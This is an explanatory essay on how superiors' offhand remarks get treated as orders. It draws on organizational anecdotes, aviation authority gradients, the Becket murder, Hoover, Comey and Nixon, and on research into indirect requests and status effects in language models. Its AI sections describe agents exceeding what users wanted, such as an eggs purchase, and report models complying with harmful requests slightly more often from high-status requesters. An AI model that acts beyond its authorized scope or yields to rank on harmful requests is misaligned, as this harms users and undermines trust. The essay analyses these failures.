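# How offhand remarks become commands, in organizations and in AI agents

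## Authority gradients, indirect requests and AI agents

People who work under someone powerful sometimes carry out that person's offhand remarks as if they were orders. In a well-known example, a chief executive at a breakfast meeting commented that there were no blueberry muffins. He was not especially fond of them and was only making small talk, but his staff sent strict instructions about his supposed preference to everyone who hosted him. It took him years to discover why he found piles of blueberry muffins wherever he went.

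The story is useful as an illustration but weak as evidence. Sutton (2018), a Stanford University professor who studies organizations, told it in *How Bosses Waste Their Employees' Time*, a column for the *Wall Street Journal*. An executive had passed it on to him, and he called it "perhaps apocryphal". CFO South Africa's *Have you ever unwittingly demanded a blueberry muffin?* repeats the story without that warning, and in this version the staff themselves make sure that every meeting has muffins.

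In the 1980s Sutton and a co-researcher studied a retail chain that was spending millions on training, incentives and contests to make its clerks more courteous. The campaign began partly because the chief executive had complained about one rude clerk. When he realized a couple of years later that his brief rant had helped start it, he ordered the company to wind it down. Sutton also describes an executive who asked his workers why a room had a new door. They took the question as criticism, plastered over the door and painted it, then put it back when he explained that he had not been complaining.

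Sutton and his colleague Huggy Rao call this "executive magnification" and define it partly by motive, saying that people who want to flatter a leader react far more strongly than the leader intended. This definition doesn't separate wanting to flatter a leader from sincerely believing that the leader wants something. Staff who believed that the chief executive wanted muffins would have sent the same instructions as staff who doubted it and wanted to look attentive.

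### Four steps from remark to muffins

The event divides into four steps:

1. The listener hears the remark as a wish.
2. The listener decides that acting on it pays.
3. Nobody checks what the speaker meant.
4. The result seems to confirm the reading.

The chain can break at any step. An assistant might hear a wish and see no gain in granting it. One question to the chief executive would have cleared up the misunderstanding before any host heard about muffins. The fourth step turns a single mistake into a habit, because the muffins arrive, nobody complains, and the staff appear to have got it right. That step failed with the door because the executive could see the plastered wall and connect it with his remark, so he corrected the misreading. A courtesy campaign with contests and prizes looks much less like a response to a grumble, which may be why the head of the retail chain took so long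 to recognize his part in it.

The muffin remark also became more forceful as it was passed on. The chief executive made small talk, his staff took it for a preference, and the hosts received strict instructions. The hosts understood those instructions correctly. The people who sent them were entitled to do so, and the hosts had not been at the breakfast where the remark was made. If the hosts had asked the staff whether the muffins mattered, the staff would presumably have said yes with confidence.

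### Authority gradients

The staff are more likely to act partly because the man at the table ranks above them. An authority gradient is the difference in power or standing between two people who work together, as the junior one feels it. The idea comes from aviation safety in the 1970s and from Elwyn Edwards, a professor of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, procedures and each other. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Fundamental Human Factors Concepts* (2002) credits him with an influential 1972 model that divides a system such as a cockpit into software, hardware, environment and "liveware", meaning the people. A poor fit between a person and any other part, including another person, can cause errors.

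Edwards coined the term "trans-cockpit authority gradient" for the difference in authority between captain and copilot. Luva and Naweed (2023), in *King of the castle*, cite a 1988 text for the term, though Edwards had presented the problem to airline pilots at a symposium in the 1970s. In his view, errors are more likely to go unnoticed and uncorrected when the gradient is too steep, as when a domineering senior flies with an unassertive copilot, or too flat, as when the two pilots have equal rank and qualifications. Edwards believed that the optimum lies between these extremes, but Alkov, Borowsky, Williamson and colleagues (1992), in *Trans-Cockpit Authority Gradient in Navy/Marine Aircraft Mishaps*, note that he did not clearly define it.

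The term "authority gradient" entered medicine through the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, according to *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*. In *Low on the Totem Pole*, Wachter (2005) applied it to a medical student who saw a doubtful procedure in an operating room and kept quiet. A Flight Safety Foundation commentary extends the term from cockpits to whole companies, describing a "company authority gradient" between the staff of a small airline and an owner who has little respect for their safety systems.

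An authority gradient can exist without a boss who decides anyone's pay or promotion. Luva and Naweed interviewed 55 rail network controllers, the people who authorize every movement of trains and maintenance crews on a line. Controllers do not manage the drivers or the track workers, but there is still an imbalance of power between them. *Authority gradients between team workers in the rail environment* (2021), by the same two researchers, reports that train drivers in earlier research described controllers as "God".

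Edwards and those who followed him were concerned with juniors who fail to speak up. Over-reading, which means treating a remark as a request, or as a larger request than the speaker intended, is a second effect of the same difference in power. In both cases the junior doesn't speak up, and a copilot who will not say "Captain, we are too low" might not ask "Did you actually want muffins?" either. But a silent copilot leaves the captain's plan as it is, whereas the breakfast staff carried out a plan that the chief executive never had. Evidence of silence in cockpits and hospitals is therefore relevant to the third step, where nobody checks, but only weakly relevant to how listeners interpret a remark or what they hope to gain. A steep gradient might even discourage over-reading in some workplaces, since a junior who is frightened enough may do nothing without an explicit order.

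### Indirect requests and two kinds of error

The staff's reading was understandable, because people often make requests indirectly. Someone who says "It's cold in here" to a person sitting beside an open window is probably asking that person to close it. The listener recognizes the indirect request by working out why the speaker would tell the person nearest the window something everyone in the room already knows.

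"There are no blueberry muffins" has the same structure. The speaker mentions that something is missing to people whose job is to supply it. Listeners cannot tell from the words alone whether the remark is a request or small talk, so they rely on the setting, including the speaker's rank. How much rank matters is a question for experiments.

Under-reading, the opposite error, means missing or ignoring a request that the speaker did mean. Sutton's column also gives an example of this, a chief executive who loved new management concepts and announced company-wide initiatives, often one a quarter, each with its own training, meetings and paperwork. Many employees learned "fad surfing", which meant complying as little as possible and getting on with their core work. High rank therefore does not guarantee over-reading, since a formal announcement from the top can have less effect on employees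 than a complaint about a clerk.

Without better information, a listener can commit fewer errors of one kind only by risking more of the other. A little arithmetic makes the trade-off exact. Let *p* be the probability, in the listener's judgment, that the remark was a request. Let *A* be the cost of acting when it was not a request, and *B* the cost of doing nothing when it was. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. Acting is the cheaper choice whenever

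*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

As an invented example, suppose an ignored wish is nine times as bad for the staff as unwanted muffins. They then do best to act whenever they think the remark is more than 10% likely to be a request. For the chief executive, unwanted muffins might be five times as bad as a missing muffin, so he would want his staff to act only if they were more than 83% sure. If everyone correctly puts the probability at 20%, the staff and the chief executive agree that the remark was probably small talk, but the staff still send the instructions when he would rather they did not. This over-reading comes from the second step and involves no mishearing.

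Before acting, the staff can ask the principal (the person or organization on whose behalf they act) a clarifying question to learn what the principal meant. At 20%, they expect to lose 0.8 by acting and 1.8 by doing nothing, so a question that settles the matter is worth asking if asking loses them less than 0.8. A junior employee who thinks that asking will make her look slow may well expect to lose more than that.

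### How an AI agent gets its instructions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) contrasts agents with models that only produce text. A text-only model can do harm, but the harm is limited because a person still has to read the output and act on it. An agent acts, observes how its environment has changed, and acts again. If an agent with access to a company card read too much into a remark about muffins, it could order several dozen, whereas a chatbot would only print an unwanted recipe. Riedl and Desai list real cases of software exceeding a user's wishes, including a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, taxes and fees included.

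Three parties shape what an agent does. The developer trains the underlying model. The operator, usually a business that builds a product on that model, writes a system prompt, which is standing text that the model receives before the conversation and that users normally do not see. The user then types messages. Suppose a travel company's system prompt allows its agent to change bookings, and a customer writes, "The hotel looks noisy." If the agent moves the customer to another hotel, it may have granted an indirect request, or it may have spent the customer's money on a passing thought. The agent has permission to rebook, but it can't tell from the system prompt whether this customer wants it to.

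The law of agency has long dealt with the human form of this problem. As Riedl and Desai explain it, a person acting for a principal has the authority that the principal states and also an implied authority to do what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to need. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the carrier, but an agent who spends $150 after being told to spend no more than $100 may have to pay the difference. Authorized scope is the set of actions that the principal has permitted, expressly or by reasonable implication. Both people and software therefore have to guess to some extent. But implied authority fills the gaps in a task that somebody assigned. At the breakfast, the staff had to invent the task itself because nobody had assigned one.

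Language models follow instructions because they are trained to. A model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but gives it no particular tendency to do what people ask. Developers then train it on prompts paired with preferred responses. Next, they use reward training, which makes outputs more likely when a person or program scores them highly. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a collection of outputs, a second program learns to imitate their judgments, and developers use that program's scores to make small changes to the model's parameters. In another form, a language model judges the outputs instead. Riedl and Desai observe that this kind of training makes models better at following instructions, and so better at inferring the parts of a request that the user left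 out. A good assistant needs that skill, and the breakfast staff used it when they wrote to the hosts.

Deference means giving another's wishes or judgment priority over one's own. Developers train agents to defer in their behaviour by making outputs that comply with a principal's instructions more probable than outputs that disregard them. But developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and helpfulness is not supposed to outrank harmlessness. An agent can defer in this way without respecting or fearing anybody, and Riedl and Desai warn against treating software agents as equivalent to human ones.

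Some of the human causes do not apply to an AI agent, which has no career and no boss to fear. Nobody will promote it, and the fines and criminal penalties that keep human agents in line do not apply to software. Other causes remain possible, at different steps. A model that has learned from human writing may have acquired the human habit of interpreting remarks as requests, perhaps more readily when the speaker sounds important. Training scores could encourage guessing, as approval and pay do among staff, if the scorers prefer an agent that guesses to one that waits. An agent may skip the clarifying question because its operator has told it to finish without interrupting anyone. The fourth step needs no motive, because a user who silently accepts work he never asked for looks, in the record of the conversation, much like a user who wanted it.

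## Historical cases of remarks obeyed and orders ignored

The muffin story may be invented, so it does not prove that anyone has obeyed a remark that was not an order. Some historical cases have better sources. In the most famous, four knights killed Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, in his cathedral in December 1170 after King Henry II of England lost his temper at court.

### Henry II's outburst

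Becket had been Henry's chancellor before the king made him archbishop in 1162. They fell out a year later over whether royal courts could punish clergy who committed crimes, and Becket spent about six years in exile. The two men made peace in 1170, but Becket excommunicated or suspended several bishops who had sided with the king. Some of them crossed to Normandy, where Henry was spending Christmas, and complained to him.

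Edward Grim, a clerk visiting Canterbury who nearly lost an arm trying to shield Becket, wrote one of the earliest accounts. In *Edward Grim's Vita S Thomae*, a life of the archbishop, the furious king says several times that he has raised up "idle and wretched men who show no loyalty to their lord" and who let a low-born clerk mock him, then walks out. Henry accuses his household of disloyalty but doesn't ask anyone to do anything. Grim saw the murder but not the outburst, and he presents the king's words as hearsay.

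Other early writers give different versions. Guernes de Pont-Sainte-Maxence, a French poet writing in the 1170s, has Henry complain that a man who ate his bread has kicked him in the teeth and that "no one has avenged me". *Who will rid me of this Turbulent Priest?* (2013), a blog post comparing the versions, points out that this speech borrows from a psalm about a treacherous friend. Guernes may therefore have composed the speech, although Henry could also have quoted the psalm himself. *The Chronicle of "Benedict of Peterborough"*, in the Medieval Sourcebook, records no remark and has four knights of the household respond to the king's mood. They see how disturbed he is, want to defend him, and leave in secret without his knowledge.

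The famous wording dates only from 1740, when the bookseller Robert Dodsley adapted a line of St Paul's and had Henry ask who would deliver him from "this turbulent priest". *Will no one rid me of this meddlesome priest?* (History Revealed, 2021) credits the "meddlesome priest" version to Edward Anhalt, who wrote the screenplay of the 1964 film *Becket*. In Grim's account Henry scolds his courtiers, while in Dodsley's he comes close to calling for a volunteer, so a reader who knows only the later line will hear a request more easily than the knights had reason to.

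The knights' intentions are uncertain. In *Murder in Canterbury Cathedral*, the historian Ian Stone thinks they set out to win royal favour, without the king's approval or a clear plan, and wanted to make Becket absolve the bishops. According to Grim, they tried to drag Becket out of the cathedral to kill him or carry him off bound, as they later confessed. When Becket reminded one knight of the allegiance he owed him, the knight answered that he owed Becket none that conflicted with his loyalty to the king.

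Henry had already given an order about Becket. According to Stone, he had sent William de Mandeville, the earl of Essex, to remonstrate with the archbishop and arrest him if he would not give way. Mandeville's party arrived after the murder. The knights were therefore right that the king wanted something done, but they went far beyond what he had asked of Mandeville. They acted on a guess about what he wanted, as officials in Nazi Germany and Mao's China later did on a far larger scale. The king's temper may not have been the only reason they went to Canterbury. Guernes reports that the archbishop of York, one of the bishops whom Becket had punished, gave each knight 60 marks of silver for the journey.

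Becket's killers won no favour. According to a chronicler's account in the Medieval Sourcebook, they didn't dare return to court, while Henry ate nothing for three days and shut himself away for five weeks. Pope Alexander III excommunicated the killers. In 1172 Henry went to Avranches in Normandy to clear himself before the pope's representatives. Roger of Hoveden, in *The Chronicle*, records that he swore on relics and the Gospels that he had neither commanded nor wished the archbishop's death. But Henry also said he feared that the killers had acted because they had seen him agitated. He promised to pay for 200 knights to defend Jerusalem for a year, to allow appeals to Rome, and to abolish customs he had introduced that harmed the Church. In 1174 he walked barefoot to Becket's tomb, where the monks whipped him.

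The oath is useful evidence of over-reading because Henry concedes in it that his mood may have worked as a command. But he needed absolution and had good reason to deny giving an order. In a letter that Roger of Hoveden copied, the archbishop of Sens calls the king another Herod who had sent out his men. Mandeville's mission is evidence against that accusation, since a king who was planning a murder had little reason to send an earl to make an arrest, but Henry might have changed his mind in a rage.

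### Hoover's margins and Eisenhower's son

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its forerunner for 48 years and liked to write comments in the margins of memos. The story goes that an employee once left hardly any margin on a memo, and Hoover wrote on it, "Watch the borders!" His staff thought he meant the borders with Mexico and Canada.

Accounts differ on what they did about it. In the most dramatic version in Snopes' *Watch the Borders!*, they sent hundreds of special agents to guard the borders. It came from someone whose college roommate said he had heard it in a lecture by G. Gordon Liddy, one of the Watergate conspirators. The Economist's *What Hoover's FBI reveals about minions, mistaken orders* also says that agents "reportedly" went to the borders.

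Cartha DeLoach, who was Hoover's assistant from 1965 to 1970 and the third most senior person in the Bureau, remembered a much smaller reaction. People throughout the building phoned each other to ask what was going on in Mexico or Canada. They called the customs service, which knew nothing. Somebody suggested asking Hoover, but no one wanted to look ignorant. Several days later a supervisor looked at the memo again and noticed its margins. *The Hoover Legacy 40 Years After Part 5* (2012) also describes only a brief "flurry of concern" over the note. DeLoach was far better placed to know than the roommate, though Snopes leaves open whether any of it happened.

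If DeLoach's memory is accurate, the misunderstanding led to a few days of worry and some phone calls. Hoover's note was a real instruction to widen the margins, and his staff were right to think that he wanted something, but they mistook the subject. As in the muffin case, they readily assumed a large purpose behind a few words from the top, and they asked other people about those words instead of asking Hoover.

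Their assumption had some basis. Snopes also reports that when Hoover went on a diet, he ordered agents throughout the Bureau to meet a life insurance company's weight standards. That order gave Bureau staff good evidence that his private concerns could become policy.

The Eisenhower story is a clearer case of a remark being obeyed. *Leaders, Stop Creating Chaos! Your Words Carry Weight!* (Byerly, 2025) quotes it from Susan Eisenhower, the general's granddaughter. Dwight D. Eisenhower, then at his headquarters in Europe, said wistfully that he wondered how his son John was doing. A subordinate overheard him and sent for John, who arrived the next day. Both men were angry. The general demanded to know what his son was doing there, and John demanded to know why he had been ordered to come.

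Susan Eisenhower was born in 1951, so she was repeating a family story. Her father was one of the two men in the room, so he was a good source if she heard it from him, but retelling has probably made the exchange of indignant questions neater. The path from remark to action is clear and plausible. John, like the hosts who bought muffins, obeyed a genuine order from someone entitled to give it, and he could not have known that it began as his father's passing thought. The mistake lasted only a day because it brought together the two people who could expose it. The general himself asked what was going on, so nobody needed the courage to question him.

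### A president's "I hope"

James Comey, who was director of the FBI when Donald Trump became president, left a clear record of how he heard a superior's words. On February 14, 2017, Trump spoke to him alone in the Oval Office about Michael Flynn, who had resigned as national security adviser the day before and was suspected of lying about his conversations with the Russian ambassador. By Comey's account, Trump called Flynn a good guy and said, "I hope you can let this go."

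Senator James Risch questioned Comey about these words at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing that June. Comey agreed that they were not an order, but said he "took it as a direction" because the president had said them to him in private. Risch answered that Comey might have taken it that way, but that this was not what Trump had said, and Comey agreed.

Risch was right about the literal meaning of the sentence, but Comey was describing what he believed Trump wanted. Expressing a hope about an investigation to the man who can end it is much like saying "It's cold in here" to the person beside the window. Comey admitted that he could be wrong about what Trump intended. Trump denied making the remark and added that there would have been nothing wrong with it if he had.

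Comey did not do what he thought the president wanted, but he also did not object or ask what Trump meant. He answered only that Flynn was a good guy, and later said he had been stunned. Unlike the staff in the muffin story, he and other FBI leaders decided to keep the conversation from the agents and analysts working on the case, so those employees could not come to treat the president's wish as an instruction.

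Comey's account is much stronger evidence than the stories about Hoover and Eisenhower, because he wrote the words down and later described under oath how he had understood them. But only two people were in the room, and they disagree. Comey's testimony also shows that an old story can shape how someone hears a new remark. Asked whether he would take a president's "I hope" as a directive, he said yes, and that it rang in his ears like "Will no one rid me of this meddlesome priest?" He was quoting the 1964 screenplay, in which Henry asks for help much more plainly than he does in Grim's account.

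### Presidents whose orders went nowhere

Harry Truman thought a president's rank was not enough to get even his explicit orders carried out. In 1952, when Eisenhower was running to succeed him, Truman said, "Poor Ike, it won't be a bit like the Army." He used to imagine the general at the president's desk, saying "Do this! Do that!" while nothing happened.

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Truman's White House, reported Truman's prediction about Eisenhower in *Presidential Power* (1960). Truman was a Democrat talking about a likely Republican president, and he was probably complaining about his own experience as much as forecasting Eisenhower's. But in 1958 an Eisenhower aide told Neustadt that the president still expected a decision to settle the matter, and that he reacted with shocked surprise when it came back undone or done wrong.

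So one man appears on both sides of the record. As a general, Eisenhower wondered aloud about his son and had him at headquarters within a day. As president, he made formal decisions that his own government failed to carry out. The comparison rests on two anecdotes, but Neustadt's analysis suggests why both could be true. He examined cases in which a presidential order did take effect at once, such as Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, and found that they shared five conditions:

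- The people receiving the order were sure that it came from the president.
- Its meaning was clear.
- It was public.
- They had everything they needed to carry it out.
- They had no doubt that the president had the right to give it.

Eisenhower's musing about John was unclear and private, but the subordinate who overheard it knew who had spoken, could summon a junior officer with a single message, and had no reason to doubt that a supreme commander might send for one. A new policy, by contrast, may need several departments to cooperate and Congress to provide money, and any of them can delay it. The ease of the task may therefore matter more than whether the words were an order. A passing remark is most dangerous when someone nearby can act on it quickly and without outside help, as the four knights could.

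Richard Nixon's aides, by contrast, left orders undone because they doubted he meant them. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, wrote in *The Ends of Power* (1978) that he often received petty and vindictive orders, such as to keep all reporters off the president's plane or to put a senator under round-the-clock surveillance. Nixon would call minutes later to ask what Haldeman had done. Haldeman would say he was working on it and keep delaying until Nixon remarked, with half a smile, that he supposed nothing had ever come of it and that was probably for the best.

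If Nixon was only venting, Haldeman was right to treat his order as a remark. This was not under-reading, because there was no real request to miss. Henry's knights, by contrast, treated a complaint as an order. In both cases the grammar of the sentence was a poor guide to what the speaker wanted. Haldeman could wait for Nixon to calm down, and he knew from experience that Nixon often would. The knights left before anyone could find out whether Henry would change his mind.

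Haldeman, however, had an interest in appearing as the man who had held Nixon back, and he published his book while in prison for his part in the Watergate cover-up. White House tapes give his account some support. They recorded Nixon demanding, on several days in June and July 1971, a break-in at the Brookings Institution, a research centre in Washington, to seize files about the Vietnam War. No such break-in is known to have happened. Because Nixon repeated the demand, it is hard to dismiss as a moment of temper, and it looks like a real order that was ignored.

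Yet when Nixon demanded a count of the Jewish officials at the Bureau of Labor Statistics that same summer, an aide, Fred Malek, supplied one. In September a White House team burgled the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the man who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. Investigators never established that Nixon had ordered this burglary in advance, so his staff may have carried it out without a request from him, even though they seem not to have carried out the burglary he demanded on tape.

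### What the stories can establish

One well-attested case is enough to prove that something can happen, and the murder of Becket comes close to being one. The early writers disagree about what Henry said, but none of those discussed here describes him giving the knights an order, and according to the Medieval Sourcebook chronicle, they left without his knowledge. Cases can also show how words lead to action. DeLoach's account, if true, identifies when somebody proposed asking Hoover and why nobody did. Comey's testimony describes hearing a wish and refusing to act on it, which shows that the two steps are separate.

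These stories cannot show how often any of this happens. People retell a remark that ended in a murder or an unexpected visit from a son, but seldom one that led to nothing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that powerful people make 1,000 passing remarks and their staff act on 10 of them. One in ten of the remarks acted on becomes a story, but only one in 10,000 of the others does. The expected result is one story of obedience and about a tenth of a story about a remark ignored, so roughly 91% of the stories end in obedience although staff ignored 99% of the remarks. If the staff had acted on 500 remarks instead, the share would be 99.9%. A reader with only a handful of stories could not tell the two cases apart, although obedience is fifty times as common in the second.

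The record of ignored orders has the same defect, because memoirs rarely mention routine orders that a department carried out on time. Comparing Truman and Haldeman with Eisenhower's subordinate therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of error are about equally common.

There is a rare record of Henry making a similar remark that no one acted on. John of Salisbury, a friend of Becket's, wrote that in 1166 the king called those around him traitors because they lacked the zeal to rid him of one man. This was as strong as anything Grim reports from 1170. Becket was in exile in France at the time and harder to reach, which may partly explain why no one killed him. Henry was known for his temper, and there were probably other outbursts that no one wrote down. The knights may have been responding to the kind of remark that the court had heard before and ignored.

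Retelling also tends to make obedience look more extreme than it was. DeLoach's phone calls became hundreds of agents, and Henry's complaint about his courtiers became a request for someone to remove a priest. People who use these anecdotes to warn leaders about careless talk have little reason to prefer the duller version, so the errors don't cancel out over many stories.

The speaker's intention is often the hardest thing to establish, and without it no one can tell whether a case belongs in this collection. A ruler may choose words that he can later disown, as planners of covert operations have done. If Henry hoped someone would take the hint and kill Becket, the knights understood him, and the murder is not an example of over-reading. Henry's oath and Trump's denial are weak evidence, because each man would have said the same thing even if he had meant his words as an order. Eisenhower's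 case is easier, because he was visibly annoyed to get what he had supposedly asked for.

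## How the speaker's rank changes what people and language models hear

Historians can't be sure what Henry II wanted when he lost his temper. His knights knew only a little more, and had to judge from his words, his mood, and what they knew of his quarrel with Becket. Anyone who hears an ambiguous remark has to infer the speaker's intention from evidence like this, which includes the speaker's rank. Experiments show that people recognize an indirect request more easily when the speaker has high rank. Language models also respond to rank, but many of the measured effects are small, and some look more like following an instruction than responding to a title.

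### How listeners find a request that nobody stated

In the standard account, set out in essays published between 1957 and 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice separated what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. At a breakfast table, the sentence "There are no blueberry muffins" means the same thing whether the speaker is complaining, making conversation or trying to get muffins.

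Grice thought that listeners bridge the gap by assuming that the speaker is cooperating with them. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the listener needs, tries to tell the truth, stays relevant and speaks clearly. When a remark seems to break one of these rules, the listener looks for something the speaker could have meant that would make it cooperative after all. Grice's name for this unstated meaning was an implicature. The breakfast staff might have reasoned as follows:

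1. The chief executive has told us that there are no muffins.
2. We can see the table, so he has told us nothing new.
3. He knows this, and he would not speak without a reason.
4. He also knows that we arrange the food.
5. He would have a reason to speak if he wanted muffins and expected us to work that out.
6. So he wants muffins.

The move from step 3 to step 5 is the weak point, because people have other reasons to speak, and small talk over breakfast is cooperative too. Grice explains how a listener can get from a description to a request, but not how likely the request is compared with the alternatives. He also explains why a speaker can take back an implicature without contradicting himself. The chief executive could have blocked the inference by adding "not that I want any".

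Sometimes both readings are correct. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Clark gave the example of a diner who says "This soup needs salt". The diner may be both saying that the soup is bland and asking someone to pass the salt.

Some indirect requests need much less inference than others. "Can you turn on the heater?" is literally a question about ability, but people use this form so often for requests that listeners rarely consider the literal meaning. "It's cold in here" is not a conventional way to ask for something, so the listener has to work out both that the speaker wants something and what it is, which might be a closed window, a heater or a blanket. Still, a listener who ignored indirect requests would miss much of what people ask for. *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension* (Trott and Bergen, 2018) cites a study in which more than 80%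 of the requests participants produced were indirect in some way.

Trott and Bergen's experiments show that listeners use what they know about a speaker's beliefs to decide whether a remark is a request. Participants read short passages that ended in a remark such as "It's cold in here". Each passage contained an obstacle to granting the possible request, such as a broken heater, which the speaker either knew about or did not. Participants then chose between two paraphrases, a request and a comment. The speaker's knowledge significantly changed their choices. A person who knows that the heater is broken is probably just complaining. Participants who were better at reasoning about other people's minds made more use of this clue.

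Staff who seldom talk to their chief executive may not know what he has noticed, what he likes, or whether he tends to think aloud. They do know his rank, so they may give it too much weight when they interpret his remarks.

### Rank in experiments with people

The psychologist Thomas Holtgraves tested the effect of rank in four experiments published in 1994. When an unconventional indirect request came from an equal, people took extra time to understand it. Its literal meaning also became active in their minds, which psychologists can detect because people respond faster to related material. Holtgraves found neither effect when the request came from a superior. People seem to have understood the superior's remark as a request without first considering its literal meaning.

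This is good evidence that rank affects the first step in a remark becoming a command, in which the listener hears the remark as a wish. The participants had no career to protect and no superior to please, so flattery can't easily explain the result.

But Holtgraves was studying requests, so his participants were right to hear them as requests, and doing so quickly was a success. To measure over-reading, an experimenter also needs to include remarks that are not requests and count how often people mistake them for requests. His results do suggest how such mistakes could happen. A listener who skips over the literal meaning of a superior's remark is less likely to notice when the superior meant nothing more.

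Rank can also sway people when it is irrelevant to the task. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) describes a 1972 experiment in which pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. The experimenters led each man to believe that his unseen partner held a different rank. After seeing the partner's answer, he could keep his first choice or change it. The partner's supposed rank influenced how often the men deferred to their partners. The men were only revising judgments, so the experiment does not show whether rank makes people mistake remarks for orders.

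Adam Galinsky, a social psychologist at Columbia Business School, uses the term "power amplification effect" for the outsized impact of what powerful people say. A mild compliment from a boss can feel like high praise, and a mild criticism like a serious reprimand. The idea fits the stories about muffins and rude clerks well, but it describes the size of a reaction without separating its causes. A listener may hear a stronger wish than the speaker had, or may hear a weak wish correctly and decide that it deserves a large response because it comes from the boss. Holtgraves's results support only the first explanation, and only for actual requests.

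In a 2006 experiment on how power affects the person who holds it, Galinsky and three colleagues asked participants to recall either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. About 33% of those who recalled having power drew the E so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to others, compared with 12% of the rest. If power makes people less likely to consider how things look to others, a chief executive may have little idea how his small talk sounds to his staff. But drawing a letter on one's forehead is very different from speaking at a breakfast meeting, and later attempts to reproduce findings from the same paper have had mixed results.

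### The same remark from a boss and from a peer

A listener may be right to interpret a boss's words differently from a colleague's. Trott and Bergen point out that "I need a coffee" can be a request or a comment about feeling tired, and that the better reading may depend on whether the speaker sees the listener as a subordinate. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference this can make.

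The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 30% of what a boss says to a particular employee is meant as a request, but only 5% of what a peer says. These figures are the priors, the probabilities before the employee takes the particular words into account. Suppose also that both speakers would say "There are no muffins" with probability 0.5 if they wanted muffins and with probability 0.2 if they were only chatting. The probability that the remark is a request is then

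(prior × 0.5) / (prior × 0.5 + (1 − prior) × 0.2).

For the boss this is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.14), or about 0.52. For the peer it is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.19), or about 0.12. The employee treats the same words as equally strong evidence in both cases, so the whole difference comes from what the employee expected before anyone spoke.

This inference is sound if the priors are right. If bringing unwanted muffins is as bad as ignoring a real request, the employee should act whenever a request is more likely than not, which means fetching muffins for the boss and ignoring the peer. The employee will still often be wrong, so one unwanted delivery is poor evidence of bad reasoning. In 1,000 such situations, the boss would say the words 150 times as a request and 140 times idly. Always acting would lead to 140 unwanted deliveries, while never acting would leave 150 real requests unmet.

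Now suppose the boss muses far more than the employee assumes, and means only 10% of what he says as a request. In 1,000 situations, he would say the words 50 times as a request and 180 times idly. The true probability of a request is about 22%, but the employee still believes it is 52% and acts every time. That produces 180 unwanted deliveries, while ignoring the remark every time would have caused only 50 errors. The employee systematically over-reads the boss because the prior is wrong, even though the rest of the calculation is correct.

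There are two reasons to expect this mistake about the prior. Subordinates may mostly hear from a boss when he wants something, so they hear little of the idle talk that his family and friends do. Also, if nobody complains about the muffins, an employee can keep a prior of 30% for years.

The assumption that bosses and peers hint equally often is also doubtful. Olson argues in *Assent and Compliance in Children's Language Comprehension* that status affects how people word what they want, so a child who outranks a playmate may simply say "Give me a block". A boss who wants muffins can likewise ask for them. If a boss who wanted muffins hinted only 20% of the time, the remark would be equally likely whether he wanted them or not, so hearing it would leave the probability of a request at 30%. High rank makes a request more likely in general, but it may also make a hint a weaker sign of one.

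### Language models in the roles of bosses and subordinates

A language model could pick up the same expectations from human writing, in which employees often act on what their managers say. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) looked for several human responses to power in six models. The researchers used 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and gave each character a short description. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs. The characters then talked for up to 15 turns.

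In one test, a character made a request that a model should refuse, such as "Tell me a dirty joke". In another, a character tried to talk its partner out of an opinion. GPT-5 judged whether the partner had complied or changed its position. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which that happened.

| Model | Harmful compliance, low-status requester | Harmful compliance, high-status requester | Persuasion, low-status speaker | Persuasion, high-status speaker |
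|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 9.0 | 20.5 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1 | 11.5 | 25.0 | 30.9 |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4 | 8.7 | 18.3 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 19.5 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 18.2 |

High status helped the speaker slightly in every row. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of harmful requests from a superior and 5.2% of those from a subordinate. That is a relative increase of about 42%, but only about two more requests in every hundred. Across the six models, the gap in harmful compliance ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. An experimenter would need roughly 1,900 conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as GPT-5's.

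Measurement problems matter more when effects are this small. Human annotators disagreed with the GPT-5 judge in about a fifth of the compliance cases they checked. Errors that affect both conditions equally would not create a gap, but this disagreement rate is large compared with the gaps in the table. Another table in the paper gives a gap of 1.8 points instead of 3.4 for the smaller Qwen model, and 1.1 instead of 2.1 for the larger Llama model. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* fairly described some of the effects as subtle.

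The design also changes the model's role whenever it changes the requester's rank. The model plays a teacher when a principal makes the request, and a principal when a teacher makes it. It might comply more often with the principal because it is playing a subordinate convincingly, not because the requester's high rank makes the request more compelling. An AI agent that books travel usually isn't told to play anyone's junior, so it might respond less to a chief executive's rank than a model told to play an employee.

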